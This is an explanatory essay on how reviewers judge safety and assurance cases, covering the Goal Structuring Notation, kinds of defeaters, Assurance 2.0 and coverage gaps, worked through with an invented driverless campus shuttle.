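# Judging a safety argument by coverage, dependence, directness and robustness

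## Safety cases and the review step that judges the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways, cars and medical devices, and in many industries a regulator must accept the case before the system goes into service. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, such as security or reliability. Since the argument is almost never a proof, a reviewer has to judge how well it supports its conclusion. Safety engineers test this by asking about coverage (whether the argument and evidence address the whole conclusion), dependence (whether a shared error could make supposedly separate lines of support fail together), directness (whether the evidence addresses the claim itself or something from which the reader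 must infer it) and robustness (how far the premises can change before the conclusion no longer holds).

Safety cases have their roots in the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Their conceptual basis dates from the 1990s, and *Safety Cases*, a paper with a short history of the research, gives most of the credit to Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York and to Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield. The alternative, still common in aviation, is to follow a standard. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set out 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit account of why meeting them is enough. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, point out that a developer can follow a prescribed process exactly and still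 leave software faults that contribute to accidents. A safety case has to explain why the evidence is enough to show that the system is safe. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Software Evidence*, write that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and that readers need the argument to see how the evidence bears on the safety objectives.

Safety cases have recently spread to driverless vehicles. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems and based them on safety cases, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The proposed technical regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, would require manufacturers to document a safety case and test their vehicles in simulation, on a track and in real traffic. Researchers have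 also begun to write safety cases for the most capable AI models, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives a worked example.

### How the Goal Structuring Notation lays out an argument

Safety cases can be very long. One for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, note. In ordinary prose of that length the argument is hard to find, so many authors draw it. The most common way to do so is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at York in the early 1990s. Its current definition is version 3 of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021); SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional community with its base in England. The notation has six main elements:

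- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, contains a single claim. The top goal is the overall conclusion, or top claim, and the goals beneath it are sub-claims.
- A strategy, a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that connects a claim to the sub-claims below it.
- A solution, a circle, refers to an item of evidence such as a test report.
- A context element fixes the scope of a claim or the meaning of its terms.
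- An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
- A justification gives the author's reason for including a claim or choosing a strategy.

In a GSN diagram, arrows with solid heads run from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The notation forbids loops because a claim must not end up supporting itself. An author should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic of the claims. The working group also warns that a GSN diagram only documents an argument that somebody has asserted, so drawing one does not make the argument true.

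Take an invented example, a driverless shuttle that carries passengers round a fixed route on a university campus. Its developer claims that it hits a pedestrian at most once per million operating hours. In outline, with invented figures, the safety case looks like this:

```
G1  On its campus route, the shuttle hits a pedestrian
|   at most once per million operating hours
|
|   C1  Context: 3 km route, top speed 20 km/h;
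|       a "hit" is any contact while the shuttle moves
|
+-- S1  Strategy: argument over each hazard on the list
    |
    |   A1  Assumption: the hazard list is complete
    |
    +-- G2  Late or missed detection causes at most
    |   |   0.6 hits per million hours
    |   +-- Sn1  Simulation: 50 million hours, 20 hits
    |   +-- Sn2  Track trials: 3,000 dummy crossings, no hits
    |
    +-- G3  Brake failure causes at most
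    |   |   0.2 hits per million hours
    |   +-- Sn3  Brake fault tree: 0.1 hits per million hours
    |
    +-- G4  Moving off from a stop causes at most
        |   0.2 hits per million hours
        +-- Sn4  Door interlock fault tree: 0.1 hits
        |        per million hours
        +-- Sn5  Audit: the interlock's supplier followed
                 its certified development process
```

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it, so that engineers can calculate how often to expect the accident. The three sub-claims divide the permitted rate of one hit per million hours into 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The estimates in the evidence are lower. The simulation produced 20 hits in 50 million hours, or 0.4 per million, and each of the two fault trees adds 0.1, for a total of 0.6.

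### Why the argument is usually inductive

In logic, an argument is valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, and sound if it also has true premises. Weaver and colleagues hold that for most systems nobody can construct a provably valid and sound safety argument, given the evidence that developers typically have and the inferences they must draw from it. Safety arguments are therefore usually inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. In the shuttle's case the simulation may really have run for 50 million hours and really have produced 20 hits, and G2 could still be false, because real students may step off the kerb in ways that the simulated ones never did. (The UK Ministry of Defence's 2007 definition of a safety case, which Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues quote, asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid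 case". If most safety arguments are inductive, "valid" there cannot have its strict logical sense.)

Rushby partly disagrees. He accepts that a safety case contains doubt, but he thinks the doubt concerns the premises, which state what engineers know about the world, and that the reasoning from premises to conclusion should be deductive. A reviewer or a theorem-proving program could then check the logic separately, leaving human judgement for the premises. If an author cannot make the reasoning deductive, Rushby wants each step labelled to show whether its premises imply the conclusion or only suggest it. He concedes that this position is controversial.

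The upper part of the shuttle's argument already meets Rushby's demand, because G1 follows by addition if the hazard list is complete and G2, G3 and G4 are all true. That leaves all the doubt in assumption A1 and in the steps from the evidence to the sub-claims. A reviewer who prefers deductive reasoning and one who accepts inductive reasoning would both have to ask whether the list leaves anything out and whether the simulation resembles the campus. Rushby writes that no generally agreed method exists for assessing inductive arguments, and the reviewers' tests are meant to fill that gap.

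### Linked and convergent support

How much damage a weak premise does depends on how it works together with the others. Weaver and colleagues took over a classification from the philosopher Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument*. In linked support, each premise addresses a different part of the conclusion and the argument needs all of them. In convergent support, each premise separately supports the whole conclusion. (The remaining type, single support, has just one premise.)

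Yuan and Kelly give examples of both linked and convergent support, though they don't use those terms. For a portable insulin pump, they list eight hazards, including overdose, underdose, a flat battery and infection. The argument that the pump is acceptably safe has one premise for each hazard. The support is linked because dealing with the battery does nothing about infection. Elsewhere they argue that a particular hazard cannot occur, first from a formal mathematical analysis and then from extensive testing. That support is convergent because each item bears on the whole claim.

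The shuttle's case contains both kinds of support. G2, G3 and G4 give linked support to G1, so if the developer withdrew G3, nothing else in the case would bear on the brakes. The simulation and the track trials give convergent support to G2, so if the trials turned out to be worthless, the simulation would still bear on every part of the claim about detection. Evidence that bears on a whole claim may still fail to establish it. A shuttle that hit one person in every thousand would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 crossings without a hit, so the trials are weak support for a limit of 0.6 hits per million hours.

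A GSN diagram does not show which kind of support the author intends, because in both cases several arrows lead out of a goal. The working group's rules treat the arrows as an indivisible combination, and even when an author draws two separate strategies under one goal, the rules count both as necessary. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that GSN's meaning remains largely informal and that experts are left to judge whether sub-claims are jointly necessary or are alternatives. Weaver and colleagues advise authors not to mix the two kinds within one step, because readers then struggle to tell distinct threads from ones that reinforce each other.

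Sometimes the question may have no answer. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, traces the distinction to a 1977 textbook by Stephen Thomas and argues that it applies primarily to ways of supporting a claim, and only by extension to arguments. Deciding how to read a given argument takes judgement, and the case for one reading may be about as strong as the case for the other. For example, the audit of the interlock's supplier could be a weak separate reason to believe G4 or a reason to trust the failure figures in the fault tree.

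Hitchcock also warns against assuming that refuting one linked premise refutes the argument. Suppose a revised fault tree puts brake failure at 0.3 hits per million hours. G3 is now false, and the argument as drawn fails. But the estimates still add up to only 0.8, within the limit in G1, so the developer could repair the case by giving the brakes a larger share of the permitted rate. Weaver and colleagues are right that a linked argument needs all of its parts, in the sense that this one needs some claim about the brakes, but that claim can differ from the one the developer first wrote.

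### The staged review

The working group recommends reviewing such arguments with a procedure that Tim Kelly published in a paper for DSN's *Workshop on Assurance Cases for Security* (2007). Normally, the organisation that develops the system reviews its own case, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. For the developer's review, the working group suggests using people who have some independence from the writing of the case, or who can put themselves in the authority's place and ask what they would find unconvincing.

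Kelly's procedure has four steps, to which the working group adds an audit of the evidence.

In argument comprehension, the reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. Reviewers complain that this step alone can take a great deal of work, which the working group calls "industrial archaeology", and that they can spend whole rounds of comments on presentation. A typical flaw at this step is a claim in the wrong kind of box. If the shuttle's developer had written "All listed hazards are under control" as strategy S1, the diagram would contain a substantial claim where no evidence could support it.

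In a well-formedness check, the reviewer examines the argument's structure for unsupported claims, evidence with no clear role, fragments unconnected to the rest, and circular reasoning. For instance, it would be circular to support G2 with the claim that the detection system is reliable, and then support that claim with the low rate of hits stated in G1. Software can do some of these checks.

An argument has expressive sufficiency if its author has explained enough for a reader to follow it. The working group's guidance gives an example that fails this test, in which the claim that an industrial press is acceptably safe to operate is supported only by the sub-claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. The connection is not obvious until the author adds the missing claim that the cage deals with the hazard of an operator's hands getting trapped in the drive machinery.

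The reviewer does not ask whether the premises together are strong enough to support the conclusion until the argument criticism and defeat step. The diagram of the shuttle's case is easy to follow and would probably pass the earlier steps. But if the shuttle reverses across a footpath to reach its charging point, a reviewer who knows the route should object, because none of the three sub-claims deals with reversing.

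Each step depends on the one before, since a reviewer must identify an argument's parts before checking its structure, and the later steps demand more thought and more knowledge of the system. The working group therefore advises reviewers to stop when a failure at one step is likely to cause problems at later ones. Continuing wastes experts' time and can lead to a wrong diagnosis. An argument may look weak at the last step only because its author has not made it clear, and the reviewer would then ask for more evidence when a sentence of explanation would have been enough. Yu and colleagues used the same four steps in 2025 as the criteria for an experiment in which language models reviewed assurance cases.

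For the step of criticism and defeat, the working group lists six attributes on which the sufficiency of an argument can depend:

- Coverage: how much of the conclusion the argument and evidence address. Evidence about some of the known hazards does not cover a conclusion about all of them.
- Dependency: whether several forms of evidence or strands of argument are truly independent. Two analyses that start from the same flawed model are not.
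- Definition: whether the author has drawn the scope too narrowly or too loosely. "The system is safe on Tuesdays" is too narrow to justify approval.
- Directness: whether the evidence addresses the conclusion itself. Evidence about how a team developed a product bears only indirectly on a claim about the product.
- Relevance: how much the evidence has to do with the conclusion. Tests of an earlier version of some software may tell a reviewer little about the present one.
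- Robustness: how susceptible the argument is to changes in the evidence. Meeting a target by a wide margin gives more assurance than just meeting it, other things being equal.

The list gives no weights or pass marks, and its wording ("can depend on a number of attributes") leaves room for others. It is mainly useful for giving feedback. The working group asks reviewers to be as specific as possible, because an author will find "lack of coverage" more useful than a blanket criticism such as "insufficient argument". If the shuttle's developer is told only that the argument is insufficient, they might run another 50 million hours of the same simulation, which would still not cover reversing. A reviewer who cites lack of coverage directs the developer to the missing sub-claim. Other faults need different remedies. For example, if two items of evidence share a flawed model, the author needs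 evidence from a different source.

The earlier steps assume that the evidence is accurate, so the reviewer audits it next. The reviewer checks that the items cited in the case exist and support the claims as stated. If a case claims that engineers have closed every entry in the hazard log, the reviewer opens the log and looks for open entries. The working group also suggests judging the quality of the evidence by how many mistakes have turned up in it, whether competent people have reviewed it, how experienced its producers were, and whether the software tools that generated it are trustworthy. The hardest part of the audit is finding facts that the author left out, since a good case cannot be selective. The search for such counter-evidence has no natural end, and it takes extensive knowledge of the field to notice that something is missing or that the evidence has another plausible interpretation.

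## What it takes to defeat a safety argument

A reviewer who finds an incident report that the author left out has to work out how it affects the case. The report might show that a claim is false, that an item of evidence is wrong, or only that a claim does not follow from its support. Writers on assurance use the word "defeater" for any reason to doubt a claim, an inference or an item of evidence. The kind of defeater partly determines how much of the argument survives and what the developer should do next.

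### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt an inference, so the conclusion may be false even if the premises are true. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence.

The philosopher John Pollock drew the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters. If an object looks red, it probably is red. Learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts that inference, because it removes the reason for thinking the object is red without giving a reason to think it is another colour. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) applies rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters to assurance cases, and explains them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is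 a bat, that undermines the premise. If Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a juvenile, that undercuts the argument, because the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group illustrates undercutting with the argument that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph. If the vehicle is on a private road, the premise is still true, but it no longer shows that the driver is breaking the limit. To illustrate rebuttal, the group imagines a safety case that claims a certain failure has never occurred, and a reviewer who produces a report of it occurring.

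All three kinds could affect the shuttle's sub-claim G2, that late or missed detection causes at most 0.6 hits per million hours. Suppose missed detections caused two hits during a 100,000-hour pilot service on the same route. If G2 were true, the chance of two or more hits in that time would be at most about 1 in 580, so the record would be a strong rebuttal. A single hit would be a weak one, since the chance of at least one is about 6 per cent. Suppose instead that the simulator logged contacts only with the front bumper, not the sides. The figure of 20 simulated hits would then be unreliable, which would undermine the evidence. Or the simulator may have counted correctly, but with simulated pedestrians who always look before they cross. That would undercut the step from the simulation to G2.

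The remedies differ too. The developer can correct the count and rerun the simulation, or give the simulated pedestrians more realistic habits, and G2 may turn out to be true in either case. But after two real hits, the developer probably has to improve the shuttle.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. The working group's guidance on reviews classifies a challenge by its target, so a rebuttal opposes a claim and an undercutting argument opposes the reasoning. Its guidance on drawing challenges classifies them by form, so a rebuttal is a supported argument against any part of the case and undercutting means introducing additional facts. An incident report cited directly against a claim would therefore count as a rebuttal under the first guidance and as undercutting under the second. The working group acknowledges the inconsistency in footnotes and promises to resolve it in the next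 version. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use "undercutting" for any evidence that is inadequate for its claim, and have no separate term for undermining. A reviewer should therefore name the box or arrow at fault and not rely on the label alone.

### How the criteria lead to defeaters

A reviewer can use the working group's six criteria for a sufficient argument to decide where to look for defeaters. The table matches each criterion with the kind of defeater it usually reveals.

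| Criterion | Question for the reviewer | Usual kind of defeater | Example from the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which part of the conclusion has no support? | Undercutting | The shuttle reverses to its charging point, and no sub-claim deals with reversing |
| Dependence | Which single error would spoil several items of evidence? | Undercutting | The simulation and the track dummies both rely on one survey of walking speeds |
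| Directness | What else must be true for this evidence to support the claim? | Undercutting | The interlock's supplier followed its process and still built a faulty interlock |
| Relevance | Does the evidence concern this system in this setting? | Undercutting | The developer changed the detection software after the simulation |
| Definition | Is the claim wide enough to justify approval? | None of the three | G1 ignores passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes hard |
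| Robustness | How large an error can the argument absorb? | None by itself | G3 survives a doubling of the estimated rate of brake failure, but not a tripling |

Most rows lead to undercutting because the criteria concern whether the premises, if true, are enough to support the conclusion. A reviewer who applied the six criteria but skipped the audit could miss a falsified test record, which undermines the evidence, or an incident report that rebuts a claim.

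The match is inexact in other ways. The kind of defeat can depend on how the author drew the argument. Because the shuttle's case includes assumption A1, that the hazard list is complete, the discovery about reversing rebuts A1. If the author had left A1 out, the same discovery would undercut strategy S1. Dependence is hard to classify because the simulation and the trials rely on the same survey, which is no reason to doubt either on its own but is a reason to think that the trials add less to the simulation than they seem to. Robustness measures how strong a defeater would have to be. An objection to the definition can leave every part of the argument undefeated, but a regulator might still refuse approval because the top claim is too narrow.

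### Critical questions for common forms of argument

Yuan and Kelly offer more specific prompts. They borrow from the philosopher Douglas Walton the idea of an argument scheme, a common form of reasoning that comes with a set of critical questions. If someone argues from expert opinion, for example, Walton's questions include whether the expert works in the right field and whether other experts agree. Yuan and Kelly propose ten schemes for computer system safety, including these:

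- In an argument from hazard avoidance, the system is safe because the developer has dealt with every identified hazard. Is the list of hazards complete and accurate, and are the controls adequate?
- In an argument from a fault tree, the calculated probability of a hazard is its real probability. Does the tree represent the causes accurately? Are the root causes independent? Are their probabilities right, and does historical evidence agree with the result?
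- In an argument from historical data, an event will be rare because it was rare in the past. Is the source credible and consistent with other sources? Does the figure deserve the label given to it, such as "improbable"? Will the future resemble the past, and has anyone modified the system since?

Several of these questions apply one of the criteria to a particular form of argument. For example, whether a hazard list is complete is a question about coverage, and whether root causes are independent is a question about dependence. Other questions address the kinds of defeat that the criteria tend to miss.

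Yuan and Kelly show this with the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, when a fire killed all fourteen people on board. The aircraft's safety case had rated a fuel leak as improbable based on in-service data. A later inquiry found that the incident database might not include every minor leak, which undermines the evidence. Maintenance staff thought leaks were far more frequent than the figures suggested, which tends to rebut the claim. The RAF had also modified the Nimrod for refuelling in flight, which undercuts an inference from earlier experience. Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking the critical questions might have prevented the accident. However, their examples are criticisms the inquiry had already made, so they are weak evidence that reviewers asking these questions beforehand would have found the same faults.

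The lists of questions also have gaps. For arguments from formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, Yuan and Kelly list only one question, which is whether the engineers performed the verification properly. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its brakes did not work for about nine seconds. The designers had made the system block braking until both wheels were down, to prevent braking in the air, but a crosswind tilted the aircraft and it landed on one wheel. A perfect proof would not have revealed this problem, because the fault was in the specification. Yuan and Kelly acknowledge this limit of such proofs, but a reviewer would need to ask about coverage as well as their question to find the fault.

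### What happens to a defeater

An objection may begin as little more than a feeling that something is missing. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, call this a doubt, and want somebody either to dismiss it as unwarranted or to sharpen it into a specific counter-claim with its own argument and evidence. After that it can go three ways. Take the objection that the shuttle reverses across a footpath:

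- The developer refutes it. For example, a site visit might show that a wall now blocks the footpath.
- The objection stands, and the developer changes the system, the argument or both. A turning loop would remove the need to reverse. Alternatively, the developer could fit a rear sensor and add a sub-claim about reversing. That sub-claim would need a share of the permitted rate, of which the present estimates leave 0.4 hits per million hours to spare.
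- The developer accepts it as a residual doubt and gives a justification, perhaps that the shuttle reverses only ten metres a night, at walking pace, after the campus has closed.

Accepting a doubt often takes the least work of these options, so it deserves close scrutiny. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system that can tolerate two faults. The developer may have good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission, but more faults could still occur. Bloomfield and Rushby say the developer should consider how likely that is and how bad the consequences would be. The resulting risk may be acceptable, or it may be large enough to prompt a review. They insist that the developer make this decision consciously and record it in the case.

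Small residual doubts can also add up. If the shuttle's developer accepted ten doubts, each worth 0.05 hits per million hours, they would total 0.5, more than the 0.4 to spare. Some doubts concern surroundings the developer does not control, such as how students will behave next year. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) classes these as contextual doubts and mentions monitoring during operation as one way to manage them.

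Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby recommend keeping a refuted defeater in the case as a comment, since a later reviewer may well have the same worry. The comment should include the reasons for dismissing the defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) notes that this lets reviewers audit the decision.

### Three ways to build defeaters into a case

Version 3 of GSN introduced a dialectic extension, a set of symbols for challenges and replies. An author draws a dashed arrow from a challenging claim or item of evidence to the part of the argument it challenges, and puts a cross on whatever the challenge defeats. A further challenge can defeat the first one and so restore what the first one defeated. The working group warns that it is easy to cross out valid evidence when the fault is in how the author used it. For instance, the objection about simulated pedestrians who always look concerns the link between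 the simulation and G2, and the simulation report itself may be accurate.

GSN leaves it to experts to judge how far a defeat spreads. In one of the working group's examples, a goal is supported by arguments about the product, the process and field experience. If the field evidence is lost, the goal can still hold, but with weaker support.

Eliminative argumentation starts with the reasons to doubt a claim and tries to eliminate them. It descends from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues hold that a successful test is meaningful only when one knows which doubt it removes. Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. An expert review has found no ambiguities, and the logs contain no user errors. They list six specific doubts, including that the experts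 reviewed an old design and that there were too few trials. They treat four as eliminated, which leaves the doubts that the users were atypical and that the conditions of use were. They write the resulting confidence as 4|6, read as "four out of six", which is neither a fraction nor a probability in the usual sense.

A team can score well on this count by overlooking doubts. If it thought of only two doubts about the keypad and eliminated both, it would score 2|2, which Goodenough and colleagues define as total confidence. They say that the total matters less than the doubts that remain, but this does not help with doubts that nobody wrote down. Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) accept this point in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*. An author who lists doubts has to argue that the list is complete, instead of arguing that the sub-claims fully support the top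 claim.

The method may still help people think of more objections. The software company BlackBerry QNX added it to GSN. Its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* reports that the company asked engineers to argue that their system is unsafe. Confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret information so that it supports what one already believes, then helps them find faults.

Assurance 2.0 keeps the positive argument and attaches defeaters to it. Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. As long as nobody has refuted a defeater or accepted it as a residual risk, the claim it affects is unsupported, and so is every claim that depends on it, up to the top. The claim is not false, because a good objection to an argument does not show that its conclusion is wrong. (The exception is an "exact" defeater, which is the precise negation of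 a claim. It allows an author to include an eliminative argument, for instance by supposing that a newly installed light is faulty and then refuting every reason why it could be.)

Under these rules, the objection about reversing would immediately make the shuttle's top claim unsupported, whereas an author using GSN could decide how much it weakened the claim. The stricter rule makes it harder to overlook a recorded doubt, but it suits linked support better than convergent support. A parent claim normally needs all of its sub-claims, so the working group's goal with three arguments would become unsupported if any one of them failed. Bloomfield and colleagues defend this by arguing that if either of two alternative arguments were enough, a developer could write only one, and there would be no point in asking for two.

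### Can a safety case be indefeasible?

Assurance 2.0 requires a case to be indefeasible. Bloomfield and Rushby define this to mean that the case is so well supported, and answers all reasonable objections so thoroughly, that its reviewers are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision to deploy the system. Their 2020 paper allows residual doubts if the developer knows about them, has examined them and has made a conscious decision about each. Doubts that the developer does not know about or has ignored make the case defeasible.

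Nobody can check directly for unknown doubts. Suppose the shuttle's reviewers finish a careful search, and a month later an engineer discovers that low winter sun blinds the cameras on one bend. If indefeasibility requires that no such fact exists, the case was never indefeasible, but the reviewers could not have known. If it requires only that they searched thoroughly and know of no credible doubt that would change the decision, they could have met the standard and still approved an unsafe shuttle. Bloomfield and colleagues concede something close to this when they allow less than total confidence even in an indefeasible claim, since the judgement may rest on a hazard analysis that nobody can declare perfect.

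Indefeasibility therefore works better as a requirement on how people search for and record doubts than as a guarantee about the system. The requirement is still hard to meet. The shuttle's case as drawn would fail it, because the case simply assumes that the hazard list is complete.

### When to stop looking

A critic could object that the search for defeaters can never end. The working group agrees that an inductive step can always be undercut in theory, and Goodenough and colleagues agree that one can in principle keep raising doubts forever. For example, if the shuttle's developer shows that the simulated pedestrians behave like this year's students, someone can ask whether they also behave like next year's.

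Making the steps deductive, as Assurance 2.0 recommends, does not end the search, because a reviewer can go on doubting the premises.

A better reply is that the mere possibility of an error is not much of a reason to suspect one. "The developer may have overlooked a hazard" is true of every safety case, so it cannot help a regulator to tell a good case from a bad one. "The developer overlooked reversing" is about this case, and someone can investigate it. The stopping rules on offer all rely on some such distinction between idle doubts and credible ones:

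- Goodenough and colleagues stop when a point is so obvious that no further doubt about it is credible and more argument would not increase confidence.
- Bloomfield and Rushby stop when no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Reviewers could then ignore a dispute over whether brake failure causes 0.1 or 0.15 hits per million hours, because both figures are within the limit in G3.
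- The working group recommends choosing a systematic process and completing it, with expert judgement along the way.

Obviousness is the riskiest of these tests, because people who already believe that a system is safe will find its safety obvious. Diemert and colleagues quote the Nimrod inquiry's finding that everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule directs effort to the doubts that matter most, but a team using it must estimate how much a doubt matters before investigating it. An outsider can check whether a team completed its process, but the process itself may be poor. Combining the last two rules therefore seems sensible. For example, the shuttle's developer could commit in advance to answering every critical question for each step of the argument, and then ask whether any remaining doubt could change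 the decision.

### Seven categories of defeaters from published cases

A systematic process needs a list of things to look for. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, compiled one from the literature. They searched three databases for papers from 2004 to 2024 and followed citations to find more. Many of the papers contained parts of assurance cases but no defeaters. After adding arguments that their own team had written for small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently labelled each distinct defeater, and the team merged overlapping labels until it had seven categories, which it illustrates mostly with drones:

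- Logical fallacies, such as predicting an eight-minute flight from the battery use in two one-minute flights. The team took its 18 types of fallacy from an earlier taxonomy.
- Contextual defeaters, such as a wind that drains the battery faster than expected.
- Evidence validity defeaters, such as wind tests that did not include turbulence.
- Requirements defeaters, such as diagnostics that nobody designed to check the communications system.
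- Structural defeaters, such as the lack of a backup transmitter.
- Adversarial defeaters, such as someone deliberately jamming the signal.
- Uncertainty defeaters, which come from gaps in knowledge, from randomness, or from "unknown unknowns".

The sample is small, and part of it is the researchers' own work, so the list is unlikely to be complete and cannot show how common each kind of defeater is. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and they leave testing with users to future work. They also worry that a fixed list could discourage people from thinking of new defeaters.

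These categories mostly sort defeaters by the source of the problem, while the criteria concern how well an argument supports its conclusion. A single category can therefore involve several criteria. Among the fallacies, omitting key evidence is a problem of coverage, and relying on a forecast of 17.9 metres per second when the limit is 18 is a problem of robustness. One of the structural defeaters is an electrical fault that disables several parts of a ground station at once. This is dependence between components, not between lines of evidence. A developer could have excellent independent evidence about a system whose parts all fail together.

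The categories help reviewers think of concrete things that could go wrong better than the criteria do. The shuttle's reviewers might never think of a prankster taping over a sensor if they asked about coverage, but they would if they considered the adversarial category. The "unknown unknowns" category is less helpful. Gohar and colleagues' example is an unforeseen phenomenon that makes a drone misidentify obstacles, but a reviewer could raise the same objection against any obstacle detector.

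## Coverage of the whole claim

An argument can have accurate evidence and careful reasoning and still fail on coverage if it offers nothing relevant to part of its conclusion. Menon, Hawkins and McDermid (2009), writing about safety arguments for software, give the example of a function with ten operating modes and an argument that deals with only seven. However good the argument is for those seven, it doesn't support the claim that the function is safe in the other three.

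Besides the 70 per cent coverage figure, a reviewer needs to know how much of the operating time, and how much of the risk, the missing modes account for. The gap may hardly matter if those modes are for maintenance, when nobody is near the machine, but most of the claim lacks support if the machine spends most of its life in one of them.

### Scope and coverage

Menon and colleagues separate coverage from scope. The scope of a type of evidence is what it could address, and its coverage is what it did address on this occasion. Suppose a reviewer examines three items of evidence for the campus shuttle and finds the following (the details are invented):

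| Evidence | Scope | Coverage | What would fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pedestrians in any light or weather that the simulator can model | Daylight only | Simulated nights |
| Track trials | Any crossing that a dummy can make on the track | Daytime crossings by an adult-sized dummy | Trials after dark and with a child-sized dummy |
| Brake fault tree | Accidents that begin with a failed component | Every component of the brakes | Braking tests on ice, because sound brakes can still fail to stop the shuttle |

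The developer can close the coverage gaps in the simulation and the trials with more evidence of the same type. The brake fault tree already covers everything within its scope, so adding detail to it would cost money and still not cover the icy road. If a reviewer writes only "insufficient evidence about braking", the developer may respond with a longer fault tree.

### What the missing night evidence could hide

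For a later version of the shuttle, the developer estimates 0.5 hits per million hours instead of 0.6. The simulation and the trials covered only daylight, but the shuttle spends 20 per cent of its operating hours in the dark. The estimate of 0.5 is therefore a daytime rate, and nobody knows the rate at night.

The overall rate is an average of the two, weighted by hours. If *n* is the night rate in hits per million hours, the top claim requires:

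```
0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × n  ≤  1
```

The daytime hours account for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of the one hit permitted per million hours, which leaves 0.6 for the night. Night makes up a fifth of the hours, so the top claim holds only if the night rate *n* is at most 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 pedestrians hit per million hours. In general, with a daytime rate *d*, a share *q* of hours at night and a limit *L*, the night rate can be at most (*L* − (1 − *q*)*d*) / *q*.

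The night limit of three per million is six times the daytime rate, but the calculation does not show whether the shuttle meets it. The limit also depends heavily on the timetable. If 40 per cent of the hours are dark in midwinter, it falls to 1.75 per million for those weeks, so a claim that holds over the year could fail in December.

Test driving alone would take far too long to settle the question. If the true night rate were 3 hits per million hours, a shuttle would have about a 5 per cent chance of driving a million night hours without a hit. The developer would therefore need roughly a million hit-free night hours to rule out a higher rate with the usual 95 per cent confidence. One shuttle running 4,000 hours a year, 800 of them in the dark, would take 1,250 years. The developer will have to simulate night driving, argue from how the sensors work in the dark, or stop the service at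 dusk.

The average may also be the wrong claim to make. If the average were exactly at the limit, the fifth of hours that are dark would produce 60 per cent of the hits. The top claim would still be true, but people who walk on the campus after dark would face six times the hourly risk of those who walk by day. A regulator who objects to that should ask for a separate limit at night.

### From identified hazards to a safe system

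The gap at night is easy to find by asking about the time of day, because every hour is either light or dark. Hazards have no such complete list to check against. Many safety cases still conclude that the system is safe because the developer has mitigated all identified hazards, but this premise does not cover hazards that nobody thought of.

To close the gap, the author needs a further premise that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of premise a side-claim, a claim that must be true for a step in the argument to work. In Rushby's aviation example, an author who argues that part of an aircraft is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them must add that no other modes exist. Similarly, someone must show that Menon and colleagues' function has no modes beyond the ten that the author has dealt with.

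In the shuttle's diagram, assumption A1 is that the list is complete, and nothing supports it. Rushby sees little difference between an assumption and any other sub-claim, since the conclusion depends on all of them being true. On that view, A1 should have evidence just as the claim about the brakes should.

Regulators ask for evidence of full coverage. In an assessment of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found the safety analysis generally satisfactory but wanted a demonstration that the list of initiating events, the faults that could start an accident, was complete. It specifically mentioned faults during shutdown and in the spent fuel pool. Both are easy to overlook if one thinks only of a running reactor.

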